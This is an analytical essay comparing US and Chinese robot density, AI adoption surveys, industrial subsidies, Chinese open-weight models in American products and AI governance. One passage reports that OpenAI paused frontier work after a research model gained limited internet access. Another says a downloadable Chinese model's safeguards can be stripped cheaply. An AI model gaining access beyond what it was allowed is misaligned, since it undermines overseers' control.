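The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot makers' trade association, publishes the standard figures. American factories had 393,700 industrial robots in 2024, according to IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025), and Chinese factories had about 2,027,000. The gap is widening because China installs far more robots each year. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, China installed 354,000 in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, and the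 United States installed almost 38,500.

IFR (2026) uses the international definition of an industrial robot, which is a reprogrammable machine that handles objects or tools and moves along three or more axes. The count therefore excludes the computer-controlled machine tools that the Philadelphia Fed researchers treated as automation. Warehouse carts, which the American ban covers, are classified separately as service robots. An arm that places screws and an arm that lifts car bodies each count as one robot.

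### Robots per worker

China also has far more factory workers. Robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, adjusts for this, but the result depends heavily on who counts as a worker. IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) ranked China third in the world with a density of 567, ahead of Germany and Japan. IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* (April 2026) gave a density of only 166 for the same Chinese robots, which put China 22nd. The United States was eighth with 307.

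IFR had changed its estimate of China's manufacturing workforce. *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a blog post by ameliakmichael, had identified the problem with the earlier estimate by dividing the number of robots by the published density. For 2023 this gave about 37 million factory workers, close to the official count of people employed by urban organisations outside the private sector. That category dates from the planned economy and misses most private manufacturers. China's 2023 economic census counted 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed people.

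The blogger's estimate of 167 for China almost matches IFR's new figure of 166, but partly by luck. The blogger divides the 2023 stock of robots by 105 million employees, while IFR divides the larger 2024 stock by about 122 million workers, which seems to include the self-employed. IFR's US figures imply 12.8 million workers, close to the number of employees alone. A like-for-like comparison would leave out the self-employed in both countries.

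IFR's newer figures, published in November 2026, give 2025 robot densities of 193 for China and 323 for the United States, according to *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*, an article in the Spanish trade publication Interempresas. If the workforces did not change, China had about 2.36 million robots in 2025 and the United States had about 414,000. The table applies those totals to each way of counting Chinese workers.

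| Workers counted | Number of workers | Robots per 10,000 workers, 2024 | Robots per 10,000 workers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, urban employers outside the private sector | 35.8 million | 567 | 659 |
| China, all employees | 105 million | 193 | 224 |
| China, employees and self-employed | 122 million | 166 | 193 |
| United States, employees | 12.8 million | 307 | 323 |

American factories have more robots per worker than Chinese ones. China's robot density is about 69 percent of the American figure if only employees are counted, and 60 percent if the self-employed are included. But density rose by 16 percent in China in 2025 and by 5 percent in the United States. If both rates continued, China would catch up between 2029 and 2031.

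Whether China met an official robot target also depends on which workers are counted. Made in China 2025 aimed for 150 robots per 10,000 workers by 2020, as Cheng and colleagues report. China reached 246 by the narrow count of workers that IFR used at the time. Interempresas reports that China's density rose by 147 percent between 2020 and 2025, which puts the revised figure for 2020 at about 78, roughly half the target. The reported density was around 50 when officials set the target, so they probably had the narrow count in mind and met their own goal, although Chinese manufacturing as a whole was much less automated than this suggested.

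### Why the AI surveys disagree

Surveys of AI use disagree on which country is ahead. Richard Gray and Michael Gary compare three of them in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* and doubt the common view that China leads in diffusion. The table adds the US Census Bureau's regular business survey and the adoption rate for key industries that Xinhua published in October 2026.

| Figures from | United States | China | Who answered | What counted as use |
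|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November 2025 | 26.3% | 15.4% | Nobody; Microsoft estimated it from data on how people use its products | A person of working age using a generative AI product |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) | People in business who filled in an online questionnaire | Regular use at work |
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | 65% | 83% | Managers with a say in AI or data strategy | An organisation "using GenAI", even if it had not fully introduced it |
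| US Census Bureau, late 2026 | About 25% | No figure | A sample of firms of all sizes | Use in any part of the business in the previous two weeks |
| Xinhua, October 2026 | No figure | Over 80% in "key industries" | Not given | Not given |

Microsoft's estimate is the most useful for comparing individuals, but it probably understates Chinese use. Its researchers start with data sent back by Microsoft software, then adjust for the company's market share, internet access and population. This method works well where office workers mostly use Windows, but less well where many people use Chinese chatbots on their phones. Even so, CSIS calculates from Microsoft's percentages that 150.4 million working-age Chinese people use AI, compared with 57.9 million Americans. Microsoft's next update, in January 2026, put the share of working-age Americans using AI at 28.3 percent for the second half of 2025.

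McKinsey's nearly equal totals for AI use in Greater China and North America seem to describe the people who answered its survey, many of them in large companies. They are often taken as shares of firms that have adopted AI, including by CSIS. In CSIS's more detailed figures, 25 percent of respondents in Greater China used AI regularly for work only and 31 percent for both work and personal purposes, a total of 56 percent. In North America, the shares were 15 and 42 percent, a total of 57 percent. McKinsey's regions also differ from the two countries, since Greater China includes Hong Kong and Taiwan.

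China's clearest lead is in the SAS survey, but only in the share of organisations that had started using generative AI. A slightly larger share of American organisations had fully introduced it. Companies can truthfully report that they use AI even if only five employees are trying it out.

The firms behind these three estimates have commercial reasons to report that AI is spreading fast. Microsoft sells AI products, SAS sells data software, and McKinsey advises companies on adopting both. That could inflate the figures for both countries, but it would not explain a gap between them. Political pressure might affect only the Chinese answers, because managers may not want to admit that their companies have no AI while the government is campaigning for it.

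The NDRC has the most obvious interest in a high adoption rate, because it coordinates AI Plus and has itself reported a rate of over 80 percent. The Census Bureau has the least interest, since it promotes neither AI nor AI policy, but it changed its survey question in late 2025. It had asked only about AI that firms used to produce goods or services. It then asked about AI used in any part of the business, and the share of firms reporting AI use jumped, so some of the measured growth in American adoption comes from the new question.

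Most of the spread in these results could come from differences in who was asked, even if no one exaggerated. Suppose an economy has 900 small firms with 10 workers each and 100 large firms with 500 workers each, and that 20 percent of the small firms and 70 percent of the large ones use AI. A survey of all firms would find that 25 percent use AI, while a survey of large firms would find 70 percent. The share of workers employed by firms that use AI would be 62 percent. An official who counts an industry as having adopted AI once a few of its firms have could report 100 percent.

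Xinhua reported in August 2026 that 30 percent of Chinese manufacturers use AI, which is the closest Chinese equivalent to the US Census Bureau's figure. It leaves out the smallest firms, which probably use AI less, and covers only manufacturing, while the Census Bureau also surveys restaurants, law firms and shops. Americans are probably more likely than Chinese people to use AI themselves, but the available data don't show which country's firms use it more. A reliable comparison would require asking random samples of firms in both countries the same question.

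### Low wages, an older workforce

The robot figures are good enough to examine what caused the gap. Under the purchasing rule, low wages should have kept China's robot density low. Cheng and colleagues cite an estimate that an hour of factory labour in 2015 cost $3.30 in China and about $38 in the United States. Suppose a robot costs $10,000 a year and does 2,000 hours of one person's work. An American factory would save $66,000 a year by buying it, while a Chinese factory would lose $3,400 because its worker costs only $6,600.

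But real wages in Chinese manufacturing grew by 9.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2016. If that had continued and the robot's price had stayed the same, the worker would have cost more than the robot after about four and a half years. Wage growth alone can therefore explain why Chinese firms began buying robots when they did. It less easily explains why they already had so many while wages were still far below American ones.

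Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, tried to measure this in 2023 by comparing each country's robot density with the density expected at its wages. He concluded that Chinese manufacturers used 12 times as many robots as American ones after adjusting for wages. The calculation used 2021 data and IFR's old count of Chinese workers, which was about 3.2 times too small. If the result scales with density, the revised count reduces 12 to a little under 4. The workers missing from the old count probably earn less than the rest, and accounting for that would raise the figure somewhat. China still has more robots than expected at its wages, but the excess is much smaller than Atkinson's figure suggested.

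In Atkinson's method, whatever wages do not explain could be due to policy or to any other difference between the countries, such as age. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing accounts for about 35 percent of the differences between countries in the adoption of industrial robots. Middle-aged people do much of the manual work in factories, and firms replace them with machines when they become scarce. Japan and Germany have older workforces than the United States and higher robot densities, at 452 and 469 compared with 323.

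China is ageing fast too. Annual growth in its working-age population peaked at 17.7 million in 2003, and that population began to shrink in 2015. Cheng and colleagues point out that robot sales took off as the growth slowed and rose faster still once the decline began. IFR expects labour shortages to keep driving Chinese demand, with installations growing by 5 to 10 percent a year on average through 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Government policy contributed to the ageing, because the one-child policy sped it up, but that policy was not adopted to promote automation.

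### Cars, electronics and new factories

Some industries use far more robots than others, so a country's mix of industries affects its robot density. Suppose that in two countries, car and electronics plants use 1,000 robots per 10,000 workers and all other plants use 100. If 30 percent of factory workers in one country make cars and electronics, its density is 370. If the share in the other country is 15 percent, its density is 235. The whole gap comes from the mix of industries, because firms in the two countries behave identically.

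China's mix of industries favours robot use. In 2025, its electrical and electronics industry installed 96,400 robots, its carmakers 78,900, and its metal and machinery firms 78,700, which together made up 72 percent of the total. Cheng and colleagues report that China produces more than 70 percent of the world's computers and electronics.

Carmakers are the largest buyers of robots in the United States. They installed 13,500 in 2025, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). Chinese carmakers installed almost six times as many. China makes roughly three times as many vehicles, so the size of the industry explains only about half of that ratio. The rest could come from lower robot prices, subsidies or the rapid expansion of electric car plants. The 2025 ratio may also be unrepresentative, since Chinese carmakers' installations rose by 38 percent that year.

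New plants matter because it is easier to design a factory around robots than to fit them into an old one. A company opening a plant can leave room for robot arms and choose parts they can grip, while one with a plant from the 1980s may have to stop production, strengthen the floor and rewire the line, which adds to the machine's cost in the purchasing rule. China has built much of its electric car and battery industry within the past decade. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Cheng and colleagues found only a weak link between a Chinese firm's sales growth and its use of robots, and they did not record the age of its buildings.

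Adjusting for industry mix or factory age also removes part of the effect of policy. Chinese governments spent heavily on electric vehicles, and the new plants then bought robots. Comparing only carmakers with carmakers therefore understates the effect of policy, because the subsidies helped create the carmakers. Making no adjustment attributes to robot policy some robots that Chinese firms would have bought anyway. The adjusted comparison suits a question about robot subsidies, while the unadjusted one comes closer to the effect of industrial policy as a whole.

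### Which Chinese firms bought robots

Comparing firms within China avoids some of these problems, since they all face the same national government. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 1,115 manufacturers in coastal Guangdong and inland Hubei about their operations in 2015. They drew firms at random from the economic census, and 84 percent of those eligible took part. Only 8.6 percent, or about 96 firms, used robots. Of those, 15 percent, or about 14 firms, had received a subsidy specifically for robots.

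Local industry explained a lot about where firms used robots. More than 20 percent of the sampled firms used them in Huizhou, an electronics centre, and none did in Qianjiang, where firms mostly make clothes and leather goods. But province and industry together explained only 9 percent of the differences between individual firms. The researchers therefore compared firms in the same province and industry that were similar in size and capital per worker.

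| Characteristic of the firm | Difference in the chance of using robots, in percentage points | Margin (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher wages | +3.1 | 1.4 |
| More workers leaving by choice | +2.7 | 1.3 |
| More manual work | +1.5 | 0.7 |
| Chief executive in the Communist Party | +2.4 | 1.8 |
| State-owned | −4.2 | 2.5 |

For wages, departures and manual work, the figures are for an increase of one standard deviation. An effect is usually considered reliable if it is at least twice its standard error, so those three links just pass and the two political ones do not. Firm size mattered more than anything in the table. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of workers went with a chance 8.3 points higher, nearly double the average.

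The link with departures suggests that firms bought robots because they could not keep workers. In an average year, 31 percent of a firm's workers left by choice and 13 percent left for other reasons. If robots had been pushing workers out, firms with robots should have had more involuntary departures, but they did not. However, a single year of data cannot show which came first, and the later studies in the previous section found that robots reduced employment.

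State companies were, if anything, less likely than private ones to use robots, although we would expect them to follow a national campaign more eagerly if officials' wishes drove purchases. But when Cheng and colleagues considered all the factors together, firms with a Party member as chief executive were 4.8 percentage points more likely to use robots, and this time the result was reliable. These firms also spent more on robots but not on machinery in general. Their chief executives may have had better access to subsidies, wanted to please officials, or simply been better managers.

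The survey covers an early stage of the policy, when cities had only begun to offer robot subsidies. The low share of subsidised firms in 2015 therefore does not mean that subsidies stayed unimportant, and it is weak evidence of how state companies respond to AI Plus.

### How much subsidies could explain

Jane Heffner, IFR's president, attributes China's success to the national robotics strategy it began ten years ago, according to Xinhua. Heffner represents robot sellers, who would gain if other governments copied the strategy. A rough calculation suggests that the purchase subsidies, at least, explain only a modest part of the gap.

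In Ma's model, a 20 percent subsidy raises demand for robots by 65 percent. If every Chinese city had always paid that rate, and this had raised the country's whole stock of robots by 65 percent, China would have had 2,027,000 ÷ 1.65, or about 1.23 million, robots in 2024 without the subsidies. That is still three times the American number. The subsidies probably added far fewer robots than this calculation implies, because most cities had no subsidy and the average rate was below 20 percent.

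Robot sales in China also did not jump visibly when city subsidies began. They rose from 15,000 in 2010 to 36,600 in 2013, before the first city subsidies in Ma's data, and then to 87,000 in 2016. Sales multiplied by about 2.4 in each three-year period. Subsidies may still have kept up a pace that would otherwise have slowed as the market grew.

Support for robot makers could matter more than help for buyers, but its effect is harder to measure. Government subsidies made up 40 percent of the net profits of four listed Chinese robot companies in 2016, according to Cheng and colleagues. Chinese brands supplied 195,000, or 55 percent, of the robots installed in China in 2025. If public money helped these companies survive and their competition lowered prices for every buyer, the policy also increased robot use in cities that never subsidised buyers. Studies that compare subsidised cities with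 unsubsidised ones would miss this effect, because prices would fall in both.

The largest cause of the gap in total robots is the size of Chinese manufacturing. China has more than eight times as many factory employees as the United States and somewhat less than 30 percent of the world's manufacturing output. Government policy helped Chinese manufacturing grow through several decades of cheap credit, land and infrastructure, but most of this support had nothing to do with robots. Chinese subsidies also cannot explain why Germany and Japan have higher robot density than the United States. Ageing and the mix of industries are better explanations, together with whatever the German and Japanese governments did.

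### How to measure the effect of AI Plus

No study has yet isolated the effect of AI Plus or the American AI Action Plan on the use of AI. The State Council sent AI Plus to every province on the same day, so no province can serve as a comparison. The American plan was also national. Both appeared within months of DeepSeek's breakthrough, while AI models were getting better and cheaper everywhere. Any of these could have caused a rise in AI use since 2025.

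Researchers could use local measures that start at different times, as Ma did with robot subsidies. If A is the share of firms using AI in a city that introduces vouchers for AI models, and B is the share in a similar city that does not, the estimated effect is

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose the share rises from 20 to 35 percent in a year in the first city and from 20 to 30 percent in the second. Both cities gained 10 points from better models, lower prices and everything else they had in common. The first city's other 5 points are attributed to the vouchers.

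But a mayor may offer vouchers because local firms are already keen on AI, in which case AI use in the first city would have grown faster anyway. Researchers can check whether AI use was following similar trends in the two cities before the vouchers began. The same kind of check raised doubts about the studies of robot subsidies. If a city ran out of voucher money, a better test would be to compare the last firms to get a voucher with the first to miss out, since they applied at nearly the same time and probably wanted AI about equally.

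A second comparison is between industries. MIIT and its partners published their plan for manufacturing in January 2026, while other ministries and provinces set their own dates. A researcher could test whether AI use rose faster after January in factories than in, for example, hotels, and whether that difference was larger in provinces that followed up quickly, such as Jiangsu with its June plan. A local boom that helped factories and hotels equally would not affect the result.

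The measure of AI use should not come from officials who have targets to meet. If a mayor reports a higher penetration rate because the city has joined AI Plus, the comparison will show a large effect even if no firm has changed anything. Model providers' bills, firms' tax invoices for software or customs records of imported robots would be harder to inflate. A study of productivity would also need data on output.

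American researchers have better data but less policy to study. The Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks and publishes results by state and industry. The survey's change of wording matters little for comparisons between states, because it affected every state at once. Researchers still need agencies to carry out an Action Plan recommendation in some places or industries before others. If the FDA opened test sites for AI tools in a few states, for example, researchers could compare hospitals there with hospitals in states that got test sites later.

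Both kinds of comparison would miss a purely national effect. If AI Plus convinced firms across China that a crackdown on technology companies was unlikely, and they all invested more, investment would rise in cities with and without vouchers. The calculation would treat that increase as one that would have happened without the policy.

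## What the difference changes for economic rivalry and control of AI

Forecasts of which country will gain more from AI rest on theories of how technology strengthens an economy, because there are no measurements of what either government's plan has achieved. Some analysts expect the country that uses AI most widely to gain most, which would favour China's approach if it works. Others expect the country with the best models to gain most, which would favour the American approach. Which view a government holds also affects how much it thinks it would lose by slowing AI down.

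### Wide use or the best models

Jeffrey Ding made the best-known case for wide use in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a history of three industrial revolutions. In Ding's account, Britain led the first because it had many mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery for many trades. German companies led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial economy because it trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine-made, interchangeable parts through many industries. Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which had more software engineers and used computers in more of its economy.

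Matthew Mittelsteadt and a co-author applied the idea to AI in 2023, in an essay excerpted in ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race*. They expected hiring, espionage, smuggled chips and open publication to erode any American lead in models. Hao Chen told the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia that, besides a good model, a country needs manufacturers willing to try robots on their production lines and a home market big enough to make the robots cheap. Chinese robot makers already have contracts with companies such as BYD and CATL, which make electric cars and batteries.

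A country can gain more output by using AI widely than by having the best model. The gain is roughly the share of its work done with AI, multiplied by how much more productive AI makes that work. Suppose country A has the better model, which raises productivity by 30 percent, but uses it for only 10 percent of its work. Its output rises by about 3 percent. Country B's weaker model raises productivity by 20 percent on 40 percent of its work, so its output rises by 8 percent.

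The argument for focusing on frontier models is that A's model will not stay at a 30 percent productivity gain. AI systems already do part of the work of developing their successors, and each generation may speed up the next. If A's model came to raise productivity by 90 percent, A would gain 9 percent and overtake B without using AI any more widely. AI could bring similar improvements in other research, such as drug discovery or robot design.

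Measuring a country's lead only in months can hide this kind of compounding. Suppose laboratories in both countries improve their models by one unit a month, and the leader is six months ahead. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to double the speed of its research. Six months later, the follower reaches the same point and speeds up too. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap in ability has grown from 6 units to 12. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to keep the follower from reaching that point, for example by denying it chips, or use those six months to gain something the follower cannot later match.

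By 2030 the two theories should give different results:

| | If wide use decides | If the best models decide |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Chinese models are still months behind, with little effect on growth | American models do important work that Chinese ones cannot |
| Productivity | Rises fastest where firms adopted AI early and widely | Rises fastest in the US, even in firms that adopted AI late |
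| Exports | China gains in cars, machinery and other factory goods | The US gains in new drugs, materials and software |
| Experience with older AI | Valuable, because firms have reorganised around it | Worth little, because new models make it obsolete |

The evidence from 2026 does not show the American lead growing. In July the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites this estimate and notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. But the compounding example also produces a steady lag in months, and tests of released models may miss stronger ones that American companies have not released.

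There is no good evidence that China is ahead in using AI either. It has far more robots, but American factories have more robots per worker, and surveys of AI use give conflicting results. The United States also leads in cloud computing, through which many firms get AI, according to CSIS. The worrying figure for the US in the CSIS analysis is that the economy grew by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025, excluding computing equipment and software. That suggests growth came more from building AI than from using it, though the calculation exaggerates this because the US imports much of the equipment. The evidence so far supports Ding's theory better than the claim that China is ahead by the theory's own standard.

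### Cheap Chinese robots abroad

When Chinese provinces pay for more robot factories than the country needs, the surplus lowers prices elsewhere, so Chinese taxpayers in effect help to automate foreign factories. Suppose buyers in another country purchase 10,000 robots a year at $50,000 each, 4,000 of them from local makers, and subsidised Chinese robots push the price down to $35,000. The buyers save $150 million a year and the local makers lose $60 million in revenue if they match the price, so the country gains $90 million overall.

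Governments often block the imports anyway, because the losses fall on a few companies and towns that can lobby, while thousands of buyers each save a little. Officials may also fear that prices will rise once the local makers have closed. A tariff of about 43 percent would bring the Chinese robot back to $50,000 and cancel the savings. Governments have already imposed tariffs on Chinese electric cars. The Biden administration set a 100 percent tariff in 2024, and the EU added duties of up to 35.3 percent to its ordinary 10 percent.

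Robots could be next if exports surge within five to ten years, as Chen thinks possible. The United States has already banned new foreign mobile robots, which gives Chinese makers more reason to sell in other countries, so a warehouse in Vietnam may get a cheaper mobile robot than one in Ohio. Chen advises Southeast Asian governments to invite Chinese robot companies to build factories there and pass on their know-how, as China did with Japanese, American and European manufacturers.

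Low prices also hurt Chinese producers. CSIS reports that total profits in China's electric vehicle industry fell by 33 percent between 2017 and 2024. Chen doubts that foreign tariffs or budget strain alone would make Beijing cut back, and expects a correction to start with a political signal from China's top leaders.

China can retaliate as well, as it did in 2025 when it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of the rare earths that robot motors need. Recent talks have avoided the sensitive goods. Under the Board of Trade, a forum that began work in September 2026, the two governments plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, mostly on items such as farm products and holiday decorations, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

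### Chinese models in American products

Software crosses borders more easily than robots do. A company that downloads a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, can run it on its own computers, adapt it and build it into a product. R. David Edelman told Brookings that some American companies are uneasy about Chinese open models but use them because they cost about 5 percent as much as American ones.

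At that price, companies can save money by automating work that was previously too expensive to automate. An American company might spend $40,000 a year on staff to sort customer complaints. If an American model would cost $50,000, the company would keep the staff. If a Chinese model would cost $2,500, plus $10,000 for an engineer's time to run it, the company would automate. Any money Chinese governments spent on the developer would then have helped an American company automate.

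It is hard to say how much of the low price comes from state support, because Chinese developers also compete fiercely with each other and have learned to train models with fewer chips. American export controls may have contributed too. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers copied open language-model projects to modify them. Around major American policy decisions, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. The researchers interpret this as Chinese developers turning to technology that Washington could not take away. These are associations, and Chinese open models were spreading quickly in those years anyway, so the controls may explain only part of the rise.

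Jin and colleagues also found that American and Chinese scientists use Chinese open models at similar rates. Researchers at American companies mention these models in their papers, but the models almost never appear in US patents. Lawyers may prefer to leave them out, so patents probably understate how much American companies rely on them.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on this reliance (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, during a seven-month investigation. The chairs concluded that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open model competes on price and performance. They said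 state investment funds, state shareholders and subsidised computing let Chinese developers sell at a loss. They also said major Chinese developers had used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and trained their own models on them.

The chairs' main security example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that was judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model, and removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

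The chairs made 12 recommendations (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Suppliers would have to list the AI models in their products, and the government would systematically test Chinese models and support an American open alternative. Airbnb could still use a Chinese model to answer its customers under such a ban. The recommendations take effect only if Congress or federal agencies act on them. In September, a separate bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was moving through Congress (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

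The chairs compared the models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. The comparison is reasonable for the cost of replacement, since a company may not know which of its products contain a Chinese model. It is weaker for the risk of being cut off, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it without updates even if Beijing stops exporting new ones. The chairs have better evidence that prices will rise, because some new licences already require large users to negotiate separate terms.

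If economic power depends mainly on wide use of AI, the United States should welcome cheap foreign models and limit them only where security requires it. If it depends mainly on having the most advanced models, cheap foreign models are more dangerous, because they take customers from the American laboratories whose revenue helps pay for the next generation. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper models.

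### Which government could slow AI down

China's government can switch off some uses of AI quickly. Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* describes how technology companies had to disable AI functions across the country during the four-day university entrance exam in 2025 to prevent cheating. No American official could order that. But the exam was an easy case, because the order was brief, covered a few large companies and had the support of most parents.

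A limit on training frontier models would probably be manageable too, since only a few Chinese companies can train them and those companies need scarce chips and the government's goodwill. Slowing the spread of AI through factories and offices would be much harder, because cities own shares in AI companies and have promised their superiors that adoption will rise. The October 2026 guidelines on jobs call for cities to be cautious but leave those incentives in place.

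Beijing may also learn too late that it should slow automation. Chen says many factory workers in rich cities are migrants registered elsewhere in the country. Those cities have no formal political responsibility for them, so local officials have little reason to report that automation is hurting them. The guidelines, issued after Chen's interview, tell local governments to watch for job losses but do not change where workers are registered.

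So far, companies have decided when to slow AI development in the United States. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Officials did not order either pause and could not have extended it.

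One company's pause does not slow the industry much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei wants a law that would let the government block risky training, but Congress has not limited how powerful a model may be. Executive Order 14409 made the government's testing of frontier models voluntary. A president could try to use emergency powers but would probably face a lawsuit.

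State direction makes it easier to carry out a decision to stop an AI activity, at least when officials can see the activity and only a few companies do it, but it doesn't make that decision more likely. Chinese leaders have tied economic growth, local budgets and officials' careers to AI, and reversing course would mean admitting that the campaign went too far. American leaders have fewer tools and have also promised growth from AI, but Congress could limit AI training without having to dismantle a national programme of adoption targets.

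Open-weight models weaken both governments' control over AI. Once Zhipu has released a model, Beijing can order the company to stop distributing it, but neither Beijing nor Washington can recall the copies already downloaded.

### Whether fear of the other side prevents restraint

Many people in both countries argue that their side cannot slow down because the other would not. Even if both governments would prefer a slower pace, both will keep going if each most fears being the only one to slow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument in November 2026, saying that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump's worry about competitiveness also helped to weaken the order on frontier testing.

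If the best American models are four to seven months ahead of China's, a six-week halt at every American laboratory would use up between a fifth and a third of that lead. Officials could reasonably consider that a large loss, but the United States would still be ahead. Fear of China is therefore a stronger argument against a year-long pause than against a six-week one.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are also evidence against the claim, because both companies stopped work without any promise from a Chinese rival. They may have felt able to because the pauses were short. Other American laboratories may put more pressure on them than Chinese rivals do, since the American laboratories are closer behind and sell to the same customers. Washington could reduce that pressure without an agreement with Beijing by applying a domestic rule to all American laboratories.

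The two governments have also agreed on some limits. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement about nuclear weapons in 2024. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI. If an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other, the channel could help officials find out quickly whether anyone had ordered it.

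None of these agreements requires either country to give up a lead. A general loses little by promising to approve an attack in person, and neither government can easily check whether the other keeps the promise. Fear of the other side therefore seems to be a much bigger obstacle to restraint when it requires a large sacrifice. A joint limit on training would require such a sacrifice, and it would need inspectors or some other way to check what happens inside data centres.

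### The Paris Call

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron presented on 9 November 2026. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine signatory governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Early reports counted fewer governments. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent took part in the meeting without signing, and that Google and Meta did not sign either.

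The developers who signed promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to have a way to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies agreed to share information about serious incidents. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration can't be enforced. It also sets no common limit on risk. Still, American companies accepted commitments that the US government did not.

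The declaration also mentions the danger of people stripping safeguards from open-weight models. No Chinese developer signed it, so its promises do not cover most of today's capable open models.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen ten days later, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position is closer in tone to the Paris Call, but China did not join it either. Beijing may prefer to write its own rules. Its 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan promotes sharing open-source AI across borders, which suits Chinese developers. Washington and Beijing seem more willing to make narrow promises to each other than to accept a standard that other countries helped write.

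### Whether "race" is the right word

Calling the rivalry between the US and China a race implies that they have the same goal. Kyle Chan argued on the Brookings podcast that the word oversimplifies the relationship, because American laboratories are pursuing AGI while Chinese officials are pursuing wide use of AI. Edelman agreed and doubted that there will be a clear moment when anyone reaches AGI. If the two countries want different things, one can succeed without the other losing. For example, a hospital in Chengdu can read scans faster without setting back a laboratory in San Francisco.

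The word can also do harm. It makes caution look like defeat and gives companies an argument against any rule they dislike. It also distracts from whether American firms will use the models that American laboratories build.

But the governments behave as rivals even where their aims differ. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200, and Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of them as they build up their own supply. Chen says Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market rose from under 10 percent to nearly 50 percent in the three years after the 2022 controls. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes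 linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls persisted despite a friendly summit.

Edelman does not deny the rivalry, and he thinks the idea of a race is more deeply rooted in Chinese policy than in American policy. That partly supports his critics, since China's push for its own chips is plainly a response to the United States.

"Rivalry" describes the competition between the US and China better than "race". Two companies can compete for suppliers and customers for decades without either winning, and they can also depend on each other. CSIS counts 286 Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges, and American firms use Chinese models to serve their customers. A government in a race would have little reason to let its companies depend on its opponent, but in a rivalry like this one it has to decide case by case. So far, Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips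 to China and imports of new Chinese robots, while leaving most American businesses free to use Chinese models.
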